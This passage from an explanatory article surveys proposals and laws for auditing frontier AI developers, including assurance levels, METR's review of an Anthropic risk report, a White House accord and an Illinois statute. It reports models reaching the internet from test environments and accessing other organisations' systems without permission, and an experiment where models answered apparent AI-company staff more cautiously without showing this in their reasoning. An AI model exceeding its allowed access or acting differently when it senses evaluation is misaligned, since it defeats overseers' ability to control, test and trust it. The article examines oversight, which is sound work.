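Brundage and colleagues, whose January 2026 proposal for such audits is the most detailed, warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one part of it. For example, an auditor might run thousands of tests and confirm that a developer's public chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks. But the company's engineers might use a version of the same model that has no such refusals and can run programs on the company's servers. The tests would reveal little about this more dangerous version.

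Models can also cause problems during testing. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. An audit limited to products on sale could easily have excluded those environments.

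Security matters because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Protecting the public service is therefore not enough if the company stores the weights carelessly. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

The auditor also has to find out how the company decides whether to release a model or use it widely internally. If the safety team asked for two more weeks of testing and managers refused, no test of the model would reveal that refusal. The auditor might learn of it from interviews, release checklists or records of objections.

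Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine computing hardware. If a developer's records account for only 80% of the work its chips could have done, the other 20% of capacity may have sat idle, or the developer may have used it to train a model without telling the auditor.

The proposal covers four categories of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as a model that makes harmful errors or pursues the wrong goal
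- poor information security, which could let somebody steal a model or users' data
- social effects that emerge from use, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

In each category, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. A higher level requires more access and time, and the auditor takes less on trust:

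| Level | Access | Time | Reliance on the company's statements | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with some safeguards switched off; a little internal information | A few weeks to a few months | Heavy | Feasible, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to model internals; samples of training logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Months at least | Moderate: conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
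| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models; the right to examine any system or decision | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Low, but the auditor assumes that the monitoring works | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Almost none: the audit should detect deliberate deception | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

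At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would still be relying on the company's own account of how it trained the model and what other models it has. Brundage and colleagues accept that this wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields.

At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests and checks that the model being audited is the one customers get. This could expose a developer that published only its best results, but probably not one that was hiding a training run. An AAL-3 audit would catch most concealment, but when the stakes are very high, it wouldn't satisfy someone who expects the developer to cheat at every opportunity. AAL-4 is meant for such cases, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need it to check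 each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its cost estimates, described as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $5 million is 1% of revenue, so money is probably a smaller obstacle than getting access and finding qualified staff.

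The levels are still a proposal, and the dates were forecasts that depended on investment. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that assess or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, and would probably get more work if developers adopted the scheme.

### What outside reviewers do now

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and has let METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, review some of these reports. METR (2026) read the unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and published a review of it in March 2026.

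METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), from May, examines Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. A model that could replace researchers might speed up work on weapons, or on even more capable AI, so much that people could not manage the risks in time.

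Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the company could no longer use them to rule much out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR received the list of questions, an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI progress. METR had also asked the company more than two dozen questions for its earlier review.

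The survey had several weaknesses. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. Five of the 16 participants first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Because Anthropic contacted only people who had chosen a higher answer, the follow-up could reduce the number of such answers but not increase it.

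One of the five never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it completely replaced researchers.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons that weren't in Anthropic's report. METR had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it had automated any important scientific field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report.

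There was a good deal that METR could not or did not check:

- It received only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees.
- Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields. METR thought this was probably right but lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to investigate it deeply.
- It didn't review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, or judge whether Anthropic was right to keep some evidence private.

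Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. METR was free to tell people that the review was under way, so a veto would at least have been noticeable. METR still wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

This was closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2 by the standards of the January proposal, because METR relied heavily on what Anthropic chose to send. It was also voluntary. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a trust with a role in Anthropic's governance could have requested an outside review of the company's August report but hadn't.

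### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino describes its four layers, which closely resemble the way large companies already organise their audits:

| Layer in the accord | Ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|
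| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use | Management's own controls |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems | Internal audit, or a compliance team |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls | The external auditor |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the fixes | The audit committee |

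The internal team could belong to the second or third line of the Three Lines Model, depending on whether it reports to the people whose controls it checks.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
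|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The companies have promised only to aim for the board meeting. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* includes the same qualification. The auditor has no deadline for finishing any work.

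The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor would use as criteria. The December statement describes the role of the team and the auditor as "to monitor model safety", but the auditor's role under the accord is to assess whether the controls work. An auditor that did the monitoring would be running one of the controls it is supposed to assess.

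Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, criticises the accord because it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could keep the promise with a thorough audit, and another with a narrow review by the firm that helped design its controls. The criticism is sound, because the accord follows the structure of corporate audit but lacks the detailed independence standards that a listed company's financial auditor has to meet.

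The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the US government is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

In July 2026, Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first US law that requires independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

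The law concerns catastrophic risk. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Many of the social effects in the proposal by Brundage and colleagues therefore fall outside the law.

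Each developer must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The Illinois General Assembly's bill requires the framework to cover decisions to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are.

The law is more specific about auditors than the accord is. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), auditors must have demonstrated competence, which includes having staff or contractors with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can pay for the audit but can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must give auditors all the material they reasonably need, but can make them read it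 on site and forbid them to take notes.

The report must describe the auditor's methods, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the law. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The state authorities also receive a redacted copy, so they may not see everything the auditor wrote. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and a far smaller share for the largest, so developers may worry more about a critical public report than about the fine.

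The developer sets its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities become dangerous, and the auditor checks whether it complied. A developer with lenient thresholds could therefore receive a favourable report, and could pass this part of the audit more easily than one that had strict thresholds but once failed to follow them.

### Proposals in Congress

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, licensed "independent verification organizations" would check compliance and also assess whether a developer's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would happen twice a year and that the draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years.

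The FRONTIER Act, House bill H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*), would also require independent audits. CBS News reports that OpenAI has endorsed it (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

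A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September to ask for mandatory, independent audits under standards set by the government. It also asked that states keep the right to pass stricter laws. The advocacy group ARI (2026) published the letter.

None of these proposals has become law, which leaves the following:

| Measure | Outside audit | Binding? |
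|---|---|---|
| Reviews such as METR's | Parts of one developer's risk reports | No |
| White House accord | Whether the controls work | No |
| California and New York laws | None, but large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Illinois law | Compliance and internal controls, every year from 2028 | Yes |
| Federal bills | Independent audits, in several versions | Not yet law |

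The European Commission's powers to inspect providers of general-purpose models are binding too, but they don't give the public a yearly auditor's report.

Illinois's audit requirement, the only compulsory one in the table, could disappear before any audit takes place. If Congress passed a three-year freeze in 2027 that covered the Illinois law, the freeze could last until 2030. Illinois would also let developers follow federal rules instead if the state's emergency agency judged those rules substantially equivalent.

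### Can anyone audit catastrophic risk?

Auditors have few agreed criteria for assessing catastrophic risk. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that there is little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise, and that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend. The Illinois law defines how severe harm must be to count as catastrophic, but it leaves developers to decide which capabilities are too dangerous.

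Under the June draft in the House, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, an expected loss of $10 billion, but fails if it is 3%, an expected loss of $30 billion. No existing audit method could reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% one, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

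Much of an auditor's work doesn't depend on knowing how much risk would be acceptable. An auditor can check whether the company followed its own rules for a release, who can copy the weights, and whether customers get the model that the company tested. METR's review shows that an outsider can also find a claim badly supported without knowing the acceptable level of risk. These are good reasons to audit now, but an auditor who has done only this work shouldn't give an opinion that the risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

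### Can audits keep up with the models?

METR began its official review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, nine weeks later. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. Annual audits would fall further behind, because a developer that releases a major model every three months would release about four between audits.

Brundage and colleagues propose a mix of periodic, event-triggered and automated checks. This suits governance fairly well, since a board committee that ignores warnings probably won't change much in three months. It suits a new model's capabilities less well, because companies would have to give auditors time to test the model before release, when they have the most reason to hurry.

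Another problem with testing, which speed can't fix, is that a model's answers can depend on who appears to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, that gave frontier models the same tasks but varied the apparent user. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer did.

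Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't appear to detect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling ordinary use doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both sampling and testing, and a large difference between the results would be a finding.

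### Do audits give false comfort?

Readers who see "independently audited" may assume that the auditor examined the whole company, even if the auditor only spent three weeks sending questions to one model. Close contact between auditors and staff could make this worse. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers, with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams. Chiodo agrees that auditors need access to people more than to documents, but warns that evaluators who work inside a company would make friends with staff and find it harder to criticise them.

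Amodei also wanted Anthropic to keep the right to redact sensitive information, but not to remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, still expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. A partial remedy would be to let auditors state how many passages the company removed and whether the public version still supports their conclusion.

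Auditors can reduce false comfort by stating, next to the conclusion, the assurance level and what the audit couldn't detect. METR did something similar when it agreed with Anthropic about the risk and, in the same sentence, called the report's evidence inadequate. A newspaper may still quote only the agreement. But without outside review, the public would have had only Anthropic's statement that none of the 16 employees thought the model met the threshold, and no way of knowing that one of them hadn't answered the question.
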